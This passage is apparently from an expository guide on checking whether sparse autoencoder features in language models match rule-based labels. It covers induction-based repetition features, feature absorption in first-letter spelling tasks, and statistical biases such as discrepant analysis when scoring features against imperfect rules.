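Kissane and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, every token after the first is predictable from the first copy, so a general repetition feature should fire on nearly all of it. The "board" feature fired only where "board" was the next token to repeat.

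The feature might instead fire whenever the model confidently expects "board". To test this, the researchers wrote a sentence about a student in a classroom who runs her fingernails along "a chalk". The model confidently predicted "board" from the meaning, but the feature stayed off. When they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence, the feature fired.

Together with the 68 misses, this result gives a more precise label. The feature seems to need both an earlier "board" after the same token and a confident prediction that "board" comes next. The evidence that a confident prediction alone is not enough comes from a few handwritten sentences, whereas the misses come from ordinary text. Handwritten sentences can separate conditions that usually occur together. In ordinary text, the model may often predict "board" after "chalk" precisely when "chalkboard" has already appeared, and it would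 then be hard to tell from natural examples alone which condition matters.

### One rule for hundreds of features

The rule for "board" also works for any other token that a model can copy, with that token in place of "board". Kissane and colleagues used this to automatically test a whole family of features in GELU-2L.

They first selected candidates without looking at any text. Each feature's direction in the dictionary has a separate part for each attention head, so they divided the length of each part by the total for all heads. They kept the 586 features for which the induction head behind the "board" feature accounted for at least 60% of that total.

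The behavioural test then had three steps for each candidate:

1. Find the next token whose score the feature raises most, and call it B.
2. Take 200 random passages that contain B.
3. Check that the feature is off on the token before B the first time a pair AB occurs, and on at A when the same pair occurs again.

A feature passed if it behaved as expected more than 60% of the time. Of the 586 candidates, 450 (77%) passed. Only 3 (0.6%) of the 500 control features, for which the induction head's share was below 10%, passed.

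The result also held in a larger model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, applied the test to layer 6 of that model, requiring a share of at least 50% for its induction head. 117 of 158 candidates passed, and none of the controls did.

These pass rates are good evidence that repetition features are common, but weaker evidence about any single feature. The test uses only passages that contain B, so a feature could pass and still fire on unrelated text. It also checks later occurrences of A only when B follows, so a case like the quotation marks before "on" would never count as a miss. This makes the test easier to pass than the original "board" rule. Kissane and colleagues describe the method as a crude proof of concept and expect many false positives and false negatives.

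The family of repetition features makes up about 5% of the live features in GELU-2L's autoencoder. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 features could not give each token its own repetition feature, even if it contained nothing else.

The strict "board" pattern matches identical tokens, but some attention heads copy or match larger units. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words. If the next word is "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window" and the word-copying heads attend to "ane". A rule for word-copying heads would have to work with words instead of tokens.

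A rule may also need information about pronunciation. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an attention head that matches rhymes in poetry. From the end of "gleam", it attends back to the line break after "dream", apparently because the two words share a vowel sound. A rule could detect this match with a pronouncing dictionary, but not by comparing tokens.

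## When the rule is exact: features for a word's first letter

Every rule described so far can mislabel some text, so when a feature doesn't match a rule, the rule may be wrong. A rule for a token's first letter makes no such errors, because the spelling determines whether " short" begins with S. If a feature labelled "starts with S" stays off on " short", either the feature does not match its label or the language model has no information about the letter.

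A model may lack information about a word's first letter because it receives each token as a numbered vocabulary entry, and the number for " short" doesn't indicate its letters. The model has to learn spelling from its training text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) therefore tests whether the model has this information before testing whether a single feature captures it.

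### The spelling task

Most of their experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for it with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. These autoencoders read the residual stream, the running total to which each attention and MLP block adds its output. The test has five steps:

1. Take vocabulary entries that contain only English letters and possibly a leading space, and label each with its first letter, ignoring case.
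2. Place the token in a prompt after some solved examples. One prompt gives T as the first letter of "tartan" and M as the first letter of "mirth", then ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with D.
3. Record the residual stream x at the token " dog".
4. For each letter, train a probe on 80% of the tokens and test it on the other 20%.
5. For each letter, find the feature that best matches the probe, and score it on the test tokens.

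The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activity into a probability:

$$P(\text{starts with S} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to fit the labels. If the probe then classifies new tokens correctly, the activity encodes the first letter in a form that a weighted sum can recover, and w gives the letter's direction. Gemma-2-2B can also state the letter when asked. It did this with high accuracy for tokens of every length, but it spelled out whole tokens less accurately as they got longer.

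A feature's encoder weights are a direction in the same space, so Chanin and colleagues chose the feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with w. Choosing the wrong feature would produce misses that are not evidence about the autoencoder. But one feature, or at most a few, stood out clearly for each letter, and a different selection method gave nearly identical results.

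They scored the 26 chosen features by precision and recall (called specificity and sensitivity in the Anthropic study) and by the F1 score, which combines the two. Each vocabulary entry counts once, however common it is in ordinary text, so these scores can't be compared with the figures for Arabic or DNA.

### Few active features, many misses

No autoencoder matched the probe. The letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in autoencoders with a low L0, the average number of features active on a token, and the reverse in those with a high L0.

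The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differs between letters. Features for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, and those for some other letters at around 30 to 50.

The low specificity at a high L0 is fairly easy to explain. The autoencoder can use many features at once, so training does less to keep a letter feature off where it is only slightly useful. The low sensitivity at a low L0 is more puzzling, because a letter feature could fire on most words that start with S and still miss a few that seem no different from the rest.

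### How the S feature misses " short"

Chanin and colleagues traced one such miss in a layer 3 autoencoder with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Its feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 score of 0.81. With that score, its sensitivity could be as low as 68%, which would be the case if its specificity were perfect.

Feature 6510 stays off on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

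This suggests that feature 1085 carries the information that " short" begins with S. To test this, the researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model was relying on that direction, not on the rest of what the feature encodes about the word.

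Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The general feature does not fire on " short", and the narrower feature supplies the first-letter information instead.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length one, at right angles to each other. On most S words only the S direction is present, while on " short" both are. An autoencoder can reconstruct this activity in two ways:

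| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the S feature on other S words | 1 | 1 |
| Activation of the S feature on " short" | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" feature on " short" | 1 | 1 |
| What the "short" feature adds | "short" direction | "short" and S directions |
| Total activation on " short" | 2 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but absorption has a lower total activation and therefore a lower sparsity penalty. The encoder can produce the exception just by giving the S feature a negative weight on the "short" direction, which cancels the S direction whenever the word is " short".

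The paper also proves that partial steps towards this solution pay off. Let δ run from 0 for separate features to 1 for full absorption. On " short", the S feature's activation is 1 − δ and the "short" feature adds δ of the S direction to make up the difference. If both concepts occur together with probability p₁₁, and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average total activation is

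$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Every increase in δ lowers this total and keeps the reconstruction perfect, so training can move gradually to full absorption. If the general concept occurs in 25% of cases and the special one in 5%, the total falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

In the proof, the combined direction can have length greater than one. If dictionary directions must have length one, the penalty still favours absorption, for the same reason it favours a single feature for digits in base64.

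Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a small experiment. They trained an autoencoder with four features on sums of four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the second stopped firing whenever both were present. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

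Absorption was less complete under more realistic conditions. When the strength of the general direction varied slightly, its feature often still fired alongside the special one, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. When the special direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both directions were present. The researchers call this partial absorption. A yes-or-no comparison with the spelling rule would not detect it, because these weak firings would count as hits.

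### What the strongest examples cannot show

Suppose the vocabulary contains 1,000 tokens that begin with S, and a feature fires on 950 of them and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100%, and both its strongest and weakest activations are on S tokens. Even the F1 score, which takes sensitivity into account, is still high at 0.97.

Researchers can use the spelling rule to list the 50 tokens the S feature missed, then check which other features fire on each. If " short" activates a feature for "short" and " snake" activates a feature for snakes, the misses have a pattern that could not be found by sampling only tokens where the S feature fires.

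Absorption may also limit attempts to control a model. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues turned off the feature for a token's true first letter and turned on the feature for a different letter. Some tokens switched completely to the new letter, while others did not change. Absorption would produce this mixture, because turning off a letter's feature has no effect on a token where it was already off. Chanin and colleagues consider these failures to activate especially serious in features that people might use to detect bias or deceptive behaviour.

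### Two ways to count absorption

A miss may come from absorption, or the letter feature may have split into several features that together cover the letter. In one layer 0 autoencoder, for instance, one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of split harmless because both features are easy to identify.

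The first measure of absorption starts with the main features for a letter. These are found by training a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on, adding a feature if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The next step is to collect the tokens that the original probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are off. Such a token counts as absorbed if ablation identifies one dominant feature and that feature is at least slightly similar to the letter's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the original probe classifies correctly.

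This measure is deliberately conservative and probably underestimates absorption. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so an ablation at the original token no longer affects the answer.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation with a calculation. For each token, they measure how much of the letter's direction comes from the main features, M, and how much comes from other features that point at least partly the same way, A. The score for the token is

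$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and the overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Tokens on which the main features already account for the whole letter signal score zero.

| | Chanin and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that another feature carries the letter | Ablation changes the model's answer | The feature adds to the letter's direction |
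| Main features on an absorbed token | All off | May fire weakly |
| Absorbing features | One dominant feature | Any number |
| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 17 | All |
| Result | Share of tokens | Average share of the letter signal |

If the S feature contributes 6 units on some token and two other features contribute 1.5 and 0.5, the new score can be 25%, while the old measure records no absorption because the S feature is on. The new measure detects partial absorption, but with the published settings it counts every positive contribution, however small, so a score above zero doesn't imply that the S feature missed any tokens. The score also doesn't show that the model uses these contributions.

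### Width, sparsity and architecture

With the first measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and fell with L0. A larger dictionary has more room for features for individual words, each of which can absorb a letter. Raising L0 reduces absorption but, as the precision results show, also makes letter features less specific.

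Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends when they applied their revised score to over 200 autoencoders. Of the seven designs they compared, the original one, which has a ReLU and a penalty on total activation, had the most absorption. Absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which also had the least absorption overall.

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries. A first group of features has to reconstruct the activity by itself, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. If the S feature is in the first group and the "short" feature is not, switching off the S feature on " short" would worsen the first group's reconstruction. Because of the nesting, these autoencoders reconstruct the activity somewhat less accurately than the best alternatives at the same L0.

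The comparison also depends on the language model. Results on absorption and other tests with labelled concepts differed substantially between Pythia-160M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling less robustly. If so, a low score could reflect missing information in the model rather than a fault in the autoencoder.

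*Tree SAE* (2026) goes further than nesting. It assigns each narrow feature to a broader parent and lets it fire only when the parent fires. A "short" feature assigned to the S feature could not fire while the S feature was off, but one assigned to a different parent still could. In GPT-2 Small, at L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders both had less absorption than a standard Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the k highest activations on each token. A fourth design, based on matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than Top-K, so better reconstruction does not guarantee more complete features.

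### Are the absorbing features really special cases?

The sparsity-penalty explanation assumes that the narrower concept implies the broader one, as "short" implies "starts with S". In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that real dictionaries do not always fit this assumption. They examined 36 of the SAEBench autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task.

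In one Top-K autoencoder with 4,000 features, the S feature missed 682 tokens that begin with S. One feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of these, but it also fired on "estanding", which does not begin with S. Across the autoencoders, about half of the tokens that activated absorbing features began with another letter. In other cases, many features shared the misses, each accounting for about 1%. Together they accounted for 50% to 71% of the misses, so absorption does not explain the remaining 29% to 50%.

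The overall miss rate is a poor measure of absorption. Its correlation with the absorption rate was 0.15, compared with 0.95 when counting only the misses where another feature took over. In Top-K autoencoders, the S feature often had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but the score was not among the k highest. Those misses came from competition between features rather than a learned exception like the one in the small experiment.

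Zhang and colleagues also question the labels. For each letter, they took the feature that fired on the fewest tokens overall while still covering 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "B near the start" might describe it better than "starts with B". An exact rule can thus show that a feature does not match a label, but the feature may still be coherent. Zhang and colleagues' selection method also favours broad features, because it requires high sensitivity but not similarity to a probe. The 5% figure may therefore overstate how badly the features chosen by Chanin and colleagues fit their letters.

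### Beyond spelling

The sparsity argument also applies to concepts other than letters. Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption wherever one concept implies another, such as when "pig" implies "mammal" or "India" implies "Asia". Anthropic's Arabic feature does not fire on "al-", which may be an example of absorption. There is still little direct evidence outside spelling, partly because few concepts can be labeled as reliably as a word's first letter.

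Zhang and colleagues found a similar break in a hierarchy of meanings. Weekdays had their own features in the Gemma autoencoders, but these often fired where the feature that best matched "time" did not. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) also measured absorption in families of related concepts. Their autoencoder represents a concept with a group of directions instead of one, so a single group can hold all the months, for example. In GPT-2, it showed less absorption for concept families than standard autoencoders with the same budget, but its reconstruction was less accurate.

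Results under the name "absorption" do not always concern missed tokens. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for a shared "fruit" direction that replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k of these are present, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features reconstruct everything at a cost of kλ. The shared feature costs only λ but leaves a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is at least as cheap when

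$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

Here the general feature remains and the special ones disappear, the reverse of what happens at " short". A rule for fruit words might match the remaining feature well, but a rule for "apple" would have no matching feature of its own. The experiments on Pythia-160M compared dictionary directions for families of nouns, and the results agreed with the predicted ordering. They did not test whether a feature for "fruit" stays off on the word "apple".

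## Deciding whether the rule or the feature is wrong

A rule for a context such as DNA or base64 is only approximate, unlike a first-letter rule. When the rule and the feature disagree, the cause can be the rule, the feature or the way the tokenizer divides the text, and someone has to read the disputed tokens to find out which. The result is reliable only if they read a representative sample of tokens and judge each one without knowing whether the feature fired.

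### How to read the disagreements

1. Write a definition of the context that covers the doubtful cases. For DNA, it should state whether the letter N, the spaces between triplets and the "5'-" before a sequence count.
2. Divide the text by document into two parts, one for finding and repairing errors and one for the final score. Put copies of the same document in the same part.
3. In the first part, find the tokens where only the feature is on and divide them into bands of activation. Where only the rule is on, the activation is always zero, so divide those tokens by the rule's score or by their position in the string.
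4. Draw the same number of tokens from each band, with no more than one from any document. Add some tokens where both are on and some where both are off.
5. Shuffle the tokens and give them to a reader who sees the passage with one token marked, but neither the activation nor the rule's label. The reader chooses "in the context", "outside" or "unclear".
6. Reveal the labels, group the errors by cause, and repair the rule wherever it contradicts the written definition.
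7. Score the feature on the second part with both the old rule and the repaired one, and report both results.

Step 4 includes agreements so that the reader can't guess whether the feature fired on an example. A reader who saw only disagreements could infer from the spaces in a DNA sequence that the rule had rejected it and the feature had fired.

It helps to show the reader each passage twice, first cut off after the marked token, so that they see only the text available to the language model at that point, and then in full. If the reader is unsure until they see the full version, the feature's failure to activate on that token is not an error.

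Sampling 50 tokens from each of four bands, for both kinds of disagreement, gives the reader 400 disputed tokens to judge. This is slow but feasible. For Bricken and colleagues' general comparison of features with neurons, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated 412 activation intervals blind. Each band's results then need to be weighted by the band's size.

### Possible causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Where it appears | Evidence that identifies it |
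|---|---|---|
| Rule too narrow | Only the feature is on | Blinded readers place the tokens in the context, and the tokens share a character or format that the rule rejects |
| Rule too broad | Only the rule is on | Blinded readers place the tokens outside the context, often in one similar-looking format |
| Tokenizer effect | Only the rule is on, at the same part of each split character | The misses disappear when one scores whole characters |
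| Onset delay | Only the rule is on, at the start of a string | The miss rate falls with each further token, and readers who see only the preceding text are unsure too |
| Another feature covers the gap | Only the rule is on, in a recognisable part of the context | A second feature fires on the missed tokens, and counting both together raises sensitivity without lowering specificity much |
| Absorption | Only the rule is on, in a few special cases | A narrower feature fires there, and removing the general direction from it changes the model's predictions |
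| A real second meaning | Only the feature is on | Blinded readers place the tokens outside the context, and many of them belong to one other describable kind of text |

A feature may fire on tokens the rule doesn't match because the rule is too narrow or because the feature has a second meaning. Checking those tokens against the written definition distinguishes the two cases, so the definition has to be written first. Without it, someone who finds a DNA feature firing on amino-acid sequences could call them a second meaning or widen the label to "biological sequences", depending on which suits their argument.

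False alarms concentrated in one kind of text can suggest that a feature has a second meaning, but a few of them don't establish it. Suppose a feature has 420 false alarms and 60 of them are in HTTP requests. If HTTP requests make up 0.5% of the data, only about two would be there if the false alarms were scattered randomly. The next step is to write a second rule that matches HTTP requests and score the feature against it. If the feature fires on most of them, it has a second meaning. If it fires on one in a thousand, it is probably responding to a narrower pattern within the requests.

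Misses can be harder to sort by cause, because four of the causes keep the feature from firing on real examples of the context. Plotting the miss rate against position in the string distinguishes an onset delay from a tokenizer effect. With an onset delay, the feature might miss 90% of first tokens, 40% of second tokens and hardly any after the fourth. A tokenizer effect continues through the whole string, because it recurs at each split character. If position makes no difference, one can look for other features that fire on the missed tokens.

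Finding such a feature does not establish absorption, because the two features could divide the context between them, as the features for letters and digits in base64 do. An ablation like the one Chanin and colleagues ran on " short" can distinguish the two cases. Some misses will fit none of these causes and should count as unexplained errors of the feature.

### Ablation as a tie-breaker

When readers disagree about whether a token belongs to the context, an ablation can show what the feature contributes there. Bricken and colleagues subtract the feature's contribution from the MLP activations at every token, run the rest of the model, and compare its predictions with the original ones. In a one-layer transformer, no information moves between tokens after the MLP block, so any change in the prediction at a token comes from the feature's activation at that token.

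In one short passage, the Arabic feature was active on every token. Removing it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens and better at predicting the full stop. In the other examples shown, the feature also made only punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts less likely. So if the feature fires on a newline in an Arabic article and improves the prediction of the Arabic letter that follows, there is a good case for calling the firing correct and the rule too strict.

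The full stop shows why a single ablation can mislead. Suppose an Arabic token comes next 95% of the time, and the feature raises the model's estimate from 80% to 95%. The feature then lowers the prediction error by log(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, when an Arabic token follows, and raises it by log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, when something else does. On average the feature lowers the error by 0.09, but one ablation in 20 would make it look harmful even though it is perfectly calibrated. One should therefore average the effect over many disputed tokens of the same kind.

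Ablation also does not show whether a useful firing fits the feature's label. A feature with a second meaning could improve predictions in both Arabic text and HTTP requests, so ablating it would make predictions worse in both. To distinguish these cases, one has to check which next tokens become less likely. If the feature helps to predict "Content-Type", it is not working as an Arabic feature at that point.

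Setting the feature to zero also doesn't help where only the rule is on, because the feature is already zero there. One can switch the feature on and see whether predictions improve, but this puts the model in a state that it did not reach by itself. Where the feature does fire, a small effect from setting it to zero is ambiguous, because the firing may be noise or another active feature may supply the same information.

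### Why features fire weakly on other text

Most of the false alarms described so far occur at low activations. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane and colleagues offer three explanations for those of their "board" feature:

- The rule is imperfect, since it misses some inexact repetitions.
- The dictionary is too small. The model probably has many more features than the dictionary, and one that the dictionary lacks may appear as a combination of several that it has.
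- Features stored in superposition interfere with one another, which would produce some weak firings on unrelated text.

Bricken and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the learned direction is at a slight angle to the one they hoped to find. Suppose a feature for Arabic tilts by 10 degrees towards the Cyrillic direction, and its encoder subtracts 0.5 before the ReLU. Arabic text with a strength of 6 then produces an activation of 6 cos 10° − 0.5, or about 5.4. Cyrillic text of the same strength produces 6 sin 10° − 0.5, or about 0.5. The feature would look specific to Arabic at high activations, but its low activations would include both scripts.

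Weak firings may not be errors. Templeton and colleagues also saw features in Claude 3 Sonnet become less specific at low activations. They suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. Alternatively, a feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ones. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

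These explanations make different predictions, so one can test them:

- If the rule is at fault, blinded readers will place many of the weak firings in the context, and a repaired rule will accept similar cases in fresh text.
- If the dictionary is too small, a larger one trained on the same activations should have a new feature for the off-target text, and the weak firings of the original feature should largely disappear.
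- If activation represents confidence, the weak firings should occur where the preceding text leaves the context undecided. Among tokens with a weak DNA activation, for example, a fair share should turn out to be the start of a real sequence.
- If the feature also responds to related ideas, readers will place the weak firings outside the context but recognise them as similar to it.

Interference predicts something else, that a weak firing depends on which other features are active. The encoder's formula makes this possible to check. Let wᵢ be the encoder weights of feature i, and let rᵢ be what remains of the activity x after one subtracts the constant b_d and the contributions of all the other features. The input to the feature's ReLU is then

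$$\sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) \;+\; w_i \cdot r_i \;+\; b_{e,i}$$

If the first term accounts for the weak activation, other features produced it because their directions overlap with this feature's. If the second term does, the activity contains something that no other feature represents. This could be a faint instance of the context or a feature missing from the dictionary, and a larger dictionary might separate the two.

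In the second transformer, Bricken and colleagues found a feature, B/1/1334, whose activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of their Arabic feature. They report that B/1/1334 is more specific than the original at activations between 0 and 1. Both features were tested with the same rule, so errors in the rule are unlikely to fully explain the original's weak activations on text the rule rejects. To confirm this, one would have to check that B/1/1334 doesn't simply fire less often on newlines in Arabic text, which the rule wrongly rejects.

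Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubt that researchers can resolve all the flaws that prevent autoencoder features from capturing a true set of concepts. They include small activations that "don't seem interpretable" among these flaws. The tests above are still useful, but some weak firings may remain unexplained.

### What an imperfect rule does to the scores

Even a perfect feature scores badly against a poor rule. Suppose the context makes up 1,000 tokens in a sample of one million, and a feature fires on exactly those 1,000. The table shows its scores against five invented rules.

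| Rule | Tokens the rule marks | Specificity | Sensitivity | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Also marks 0.2% of other tokens | 2,998 | 100% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Also marks 0.6% of other tokens | 6,994 | 100% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Catches only 60% of the context | 600 | 60% | 100% | 0.77 |
| Catches 60% and marks 0.2% of other tokens | 2,598 | 60% | 23% | 0.37 |

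A rule that is too broad lowers the feature's measured sensitivity, and one that is too narrow lowers its measured specificity. At this base rate, a rule that wrongly matches 0.2% of tokens adds two wrong tokens for every right one. A rate of 0.6% would limit a perfect feature to a correlation of 0.38, the value measured for the base64 feature. Such a low correlation is therefore compatible with a very good feature, though this doesn't establish that the base64 rule was this broad.

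For the general case, let π be the base rate. The rule marks a share *a* of the context and a share *b* of all other tokens, and the feature fires on shares *s* and *e* of the same two groups. If the rule and the feature err independently, both are on for a share πsa + (1 − π)eb of all tokens, so

$$\text{measured specificity} = \frac{\pi s a + (1-\pi)eb}{\pi s + (1-\pi)e}$$

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{\pi s a + (1-\pi)eb}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

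The correlation has a simpler form. Under the same assumption, the covariance between feature and rule is π(1 − π)(s − e)(a − b), which has one factor for the feature and one for the rule. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{feature}} \times r_{\text{rule}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the correlations of the feature and the rule with the true context. A feature therefore cannot score higher than the rule itself would. If a blinded reading suggests that the rule's correlation with the true context is 0.67, a measured value of 0.50 implies about 0.75 for the feature. The product also holds for graded activations, as long as the rule's label carries no information about the activation beyond what the true context already gives.

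Independence means that, within the context, the feature is no more likely to fire on tokens the rule catches than on those it misses, and the same holds outside the context. String rules often violate this assumption. For example, "GATTACA" in a film review matches a DNA rule because it looks like DNA, and a DNA feature may well fire on it for the same reason. Shared errors like this raise the measured scores. If the correction gives the feature a correlation above 1, which is impossible, either the errors are not independent or the estimate for the rule is too low.

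### Errors that the rule and the feature share

Reading only the cases where the rule and the feature disagree seems efficient, since the agreements look settled. Medical researchers used the same shortcut when new laboratory tests for infections began to detect cases that the older reference test had missed. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes this procedure, called discrepant analysis. Laboratories retest specimens that are positive on the new test but negative on the reference test, and reclassify the patient as infected if the further tests are positive.

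An invented sample of one million tokens shows what goes wrong. The columns give the truth, which an evaluator would not know in advance.

| | In the context | Outside it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both on | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Only the feature on | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Only the rule on | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Both off | 40 | 997,960 | 998,000 |

Suppose a reader now judges all 1,300 disagreements correctly. The 160 real examples that the rule missed become hits, and the 840 tokens that it wrongly marked no longer count as misses.

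| | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scored against the rule | 70% | 41% |
| After reading the disagreements | 86% | 84% |
| True value | 80% | 80% |

Reading the disagreements removes most of the rule's errors but makes the feature look better than it is. The 60 tokens on which the rule and the feature both wrongly fired still count as hits, and the 40 that both missed are not counted as misses. Every correction also favours the feature. A false alarm can become a hit, and a miss can be dropped, but a hit cannot become a false alarm because nobody rereads the hits.

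*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) finds that the bias in laboratory tests is usually positive, and its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests, including the one that settles the disagreements. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, calls the method biased and unscientific, and rejects the defence that its estimates of textbook specificity show little bias. In the invented sample, the bias in textbook specificity is less than 0.01 percentage points because the denominator includes nearly a million true negatives, but the bias in the other kind of specificity is 6 points.

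The "board" study has a similar gap. Kissane and colleagues read the feature's 68 misses, which allowed them to excuse those misses but not to find examples that both the feature and the rule had missed.

Correcting the specificity is fairly easy because the rule and the feature are both on at only 700 tokens. A reader who judges 100 of them would find about nine outside the context. Subtracting that share from the hits brings the estimate close to 80%.

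The tokens where both are off are much harder to check. A reader who samples 200 of the 998,000 at random will almost certainly find no real examples, but this is weak evidence that there are none. If a share *p* of these tokens were real examples that both missed, the chance of finding none in 200 would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 1.5%. There could therefore still be about 15,000 misses, 15 times the size of the whole context. To lower that limit to 40, the reader would have to judge about 75,000 tokens and find no real examples.

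A better approach is to search where misses are likely. For DNA, one could write a loose pattern that accepts short runs, spaces and the letter N, apply it to the tokens where both the rule and the feature are off, and read a sample of the tokens it selects. If it selects 2,000 tokens and a reader finds four real examples of DNA in a sample of 200, the estimate is 40 misses among the 2,000, with a 95% range from about 11 to 100. One can also search documents from a source known to contain the context, such as a genetics database. Neither method finds misses outside the places searched.

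One can also estimate the shared misses from the other cells. If the feature and the rule err independently within the context, the number that both miss is

$$\frac{\text{only feature} \times \text{only rule}}{\text{both}} = \frac{160 \times 160}{640} = 40$$

counting only tokens that readers have placed in the context. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The figure will be too low if some examples are difficult for both, as the opening tokens of a DNA sequence probably are.

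In this sample, the feature wrongly fires on 200 tokens and the rule wrongly marks 900. If these errors were independent, they would overlap on 0.2 tokens on average, but they overlap on 60. The independence assumption can therefore be far off, and even a few shared false alarms are good reason to distrust the formulas for an imperfect rule.

### Repairing the rule without fitting it to the feature

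Revising the rule after each disagreement tends to bring it closer to the feature. At the extreme, someone could list every string on which the feature fires and call the list a rule. The list would match the feature perfectly, but that agreement would be no evidence of what the feature means.

Incorporation bias arises in medical studies when the result of a test helps to determine the diagnosis against which researchers then judge that test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in an article for emergency physicians, list it as one of five main types of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. A reader who accepts a doubtful string as DNA because the DNA feature fired on it introduces the same bias, even if the rule never changes.

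Testing a repaired rule on fresh text can show that some repairs are too narrow. Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in the first part of the text, and that the rule initially marks 700 of them. Allowing spaces between triplets adds 160. Someone then adds the exact strings behind another 100 firings, raising the measured specificity to 96%. In a second part, also with 1,000 firings, the original rule might again mark 700 and the clause about spaces another 160, but the exact strings only 5, so specificity would be 86.5%. The drop of almost ten points suggests that the rule was partly fitted to strings peculiar to the first part.

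However, testing a revised rule on fresh text does not show whether the revision changed the rule's meaning. Suppose a DNA feature also fires on amino-acid sequences, and someone extends the rule to accept them. Specificity will rise on the second part too, because the feature behaves the same way there. The score then confirms that the new rule predicts the feature, but no longer that the feature detects DNA. Similarly, changing the label of the "board" feature from "this token came before 'board' earlier" to "'board' is likely to be copied next" may well improve it, but the new label is a different hypothesis.

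The written definition limits this drift if every repair to the rule can be justified without mentioning the feature. Biologists use N for an unknown base, so a rule for DNA should accept N whether or not the feature fires on it. A repair must also count against the feature where the two disagree. For example, a clause that admits spaces will add some tokens on which the feature is off, and these must count as new misses. If someone repairs only the false alarms, the rule will expand to fit the feature and make it look more specific.

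Once someone revises the rule again based on disagreements in the second part of the text, that part no longer works as a test, and the next score needs a third part. This is easy with a large dataset, and setting aside several parts at the start allows for more than one round of revision.

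## What agreement with a rule shows about monosemanticity

A careful comparison with a rule can show that a feature fires almost only in one context. Bricken and colleagues wanted to show this so they could argue that the feature is monosemantic. They reason that polysemantic neurons typically respond to clearly unrelated things, such as Korean text and HTTP requests. If one rare context accounts for nearly all of a feature's firings, few can come from anything unrelated, so the feature is not polysemantic in the typical way.

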